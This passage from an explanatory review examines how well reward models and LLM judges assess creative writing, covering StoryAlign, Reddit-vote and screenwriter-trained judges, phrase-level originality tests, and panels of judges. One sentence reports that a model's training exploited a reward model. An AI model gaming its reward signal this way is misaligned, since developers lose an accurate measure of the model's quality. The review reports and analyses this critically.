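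The researchers later retrained the model to teach it about better human prose. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each assigned a 7.5. The retrained model rated award-winning authors, including those five, above MFA students, and both above language models. The researchers treat this as a sign that it had learned to recognize quality. But nobody had rated the added paragraphs individually, and the ranking roughly repeats the order of the assigned scores. A model that had learned only to recognize each type of author could have produced the same ranking without judging quality.

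The edit-trained reward model also did badly on whole stories. *StoryAlign* tested whether reward models could pick the best of four stories, and this model chose correctly 24.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The score may not reflect poor judgment, because the model had learned from paragraphs rather than whole stories. Most of the labels in *StoryAlign* also began as rankings by four language models, which people then checked, so a judge that shared expert writers' preferences could lose points.

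### Learning from votes, screenwriters and rewritten stories

Fein and colleagues avoided the detection problem by using almost only human stories. Their 43,827 training pairs come from Reddit stories posted before 2023. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes was posted later, so its lead can't be due to more time online. The best reward model picked the more popular story in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the best ready-made judge. A few of the test stories, which date from 2023 or later, may be machine-written, but the model had little chance to learn a difference between human and machine text from its training stories.

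The gain was small on new machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people recruited online compared the story the reward model ranked highest of the 64 with the one it ranked lowest. They chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. However, general readers agree with one another so little that a judge could hardly do much better unless the stories differed more.

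The same reward model chose the author's paragraph in 50.2% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, so it had neither GPT-4o's strong preference for machine text nor the assumed preference for published authors. Baldo and colleagues' training exploited this model, so human votes and careful filtering did not make it safe to optimize against.

In *StoryAlign*, researchers trained a reward model directly on pairs of human and machine stories. It learned quickly but performed poorly, which they attribute largely to surface differences between the two kinds of story. So they also built pairs in which models wrote both stories, but only one model had seen how the human author continued the plot. After checking 20 examples, they assumed that this model's version was better.

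The final reward model chose the best of four stories 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. Its training data still included about 30,000 pairs of a human story and a machine rewrite, so detecting machine text may have helped it on the pairs with human stories. A language model also judged more than half of the roughly 100,000 training pairs, so the reward model learned in part from the kind of taste it was supposed to correct.

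A further test used only machine-written stories, so the new model couldn't do well by recognizing human authors. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. The new model's pick was worse than another reward model's pick less than 30% of the time.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected professional screenwriters' choices on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations to train another judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair, and the researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever continuation came first. They trained the judge on these analyses, then on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed. It matched screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper does not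 state who wrote the test stories, so the judge may have matched screenwriters by telling human writing from machine writing.

The researchers also used this judge to train a writing model. In 300 comparisons, people preferred its stories 59.1% of the time and Gemini's 25.4%, with the rest tied. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because people read the trained model's stories. The model also beat a version trained with a single-number reward, but that reward model had matched screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs, so the comparison may mostly show that training with an inaccurate reward model works poorly.

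It is unclear whether a judge benefits from writing out its reasons. Li and colleagues' judge, which did so, performed much better than the version that gave only a single number, but Fein and colleagues' generative judges fell to 72% when they also learned to write explanations. The difference may come from the training material, because Li and colleagues removed every analysis that led to the wrong verdict, then rewarded the judge for correct choices.

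### Can models imitate close reading?

All of these judges evaluate whole texts. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the particular phrases that expert readers notice. Twenty-six professional writers read passages by *New Yorker* authors and by language models, and made 8,618 judgments of whether a phrase was original, made sense by itself, and fit its context. GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs," for example, did not fit its context.

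Models then had to find the phrases that at least one expert had called original and, separately, those that did not fit. The researchers measured success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the phrases a model finds that match an expert's, and recall is the share of the experts' phrases that the model finds. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 with a few examples scored about 41 for original phrases, compared with 10 for random selection. For phrases that did not fit, it scored about 14, compared with 2 for random selection, and no model reached 20. Models trained further on the experts' judgments did worse than the large ready-made ones.

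Experts often disagree about single phrases, so nobody could score 100, but the difference between the two tasks could explain much of judges' taste. A judge that notices a metaphor is unusual but not that it makes no sense will give credit for originality and take nothing off, which is roughly what the EQ-Bench grader did with Kimi's story.

To test GPT-5 on new text, Saakyan and colleagues used 450 expert judgments comparing MFA writers' imitations of famous authors with models' imitations. Experts tended to prefer the text in which GPT-5 found more original phrases for its length. The number of ill-fitting phrases it found did not predict their choice. But every pair had one human text and one machine text, and the analysis did not separate originality from authorship, so the result would look the same if GPT-5 found more original phrases in human writing.

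The study also found that scores from a reward model trained on edits predicted the experts' judgments of both originality and fit, while Pangram's scores did not. This is only weak evidence that the reward model measures quality and doesn't just detect machine text, because Pangram's result is unexplained. Pangram had separated the human and machine passages perfectly, and the experts judged human phrases creative more often, so its scores should have predicted creativity at least a little.

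### Panels, repeated votes and explicit criteria

Training a judge is expensive, so many developers try to improve ready-made ones. A panel of judges is an obvious remedy, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a task with known answers. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

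where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. That task was not creative writing, but the close agreement among the judges of the five-sentence stories points the same way.

The data on creative texts are also discouraging. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, compared human ratings with majority votes by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. The correlation was 0.31 for creativity and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, for attractiveness. A panel of weaker models did better on creativity, at 0.42, but neither panel beat the best single model overall.

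Unanimous verdicts may be somewhat more reliable. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used analogies and blended concepts instead of stories. Its panel of three judges matched a human rater 66% of the time, and 75% when all three agreed. The rater was one of the researchers, so the figures are weak evidence about readers in general.

Asking the same judge several times also helps a little. Eight votes raised the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge on creative writing from 57.5% to 59.2%. Repetition reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for ornate prose. Including examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o more, though Chakrabarty and colleagues found no further gain beyond five.

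Explicit criteria against ornament have a mixed record. EQ-Bench has two, and Kimi's story lost marks on both for its excess, but high marks on the other criteria outweighed them. Dynalize instead deducts a fixed amount for each flaw in a draft, however impressive the rest of the story is. No published experiment seems to have added such a deduction to an ordinary LLM judge and checked whether its verdicts moved closer to readers'.

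Rewarding unusual wording would be a poor substitute. Saakyan and colleagues sorted phrases by how rare their word sequences were in the models' training data. When experts judged phrases from the rarest quarter, they did not consider them creative 91% of the time. In text by the open models in the study, rarer phrases were also less likely to fit their context.

The remedy also depends on whether the judge can recognize the flaw. A program can count words, and a model can probably notice that a story has three epilogues. But a criterion against nonsensical metaphors may do little if current judges miss most of them, so developers who want to train on it still need people to read the stories.
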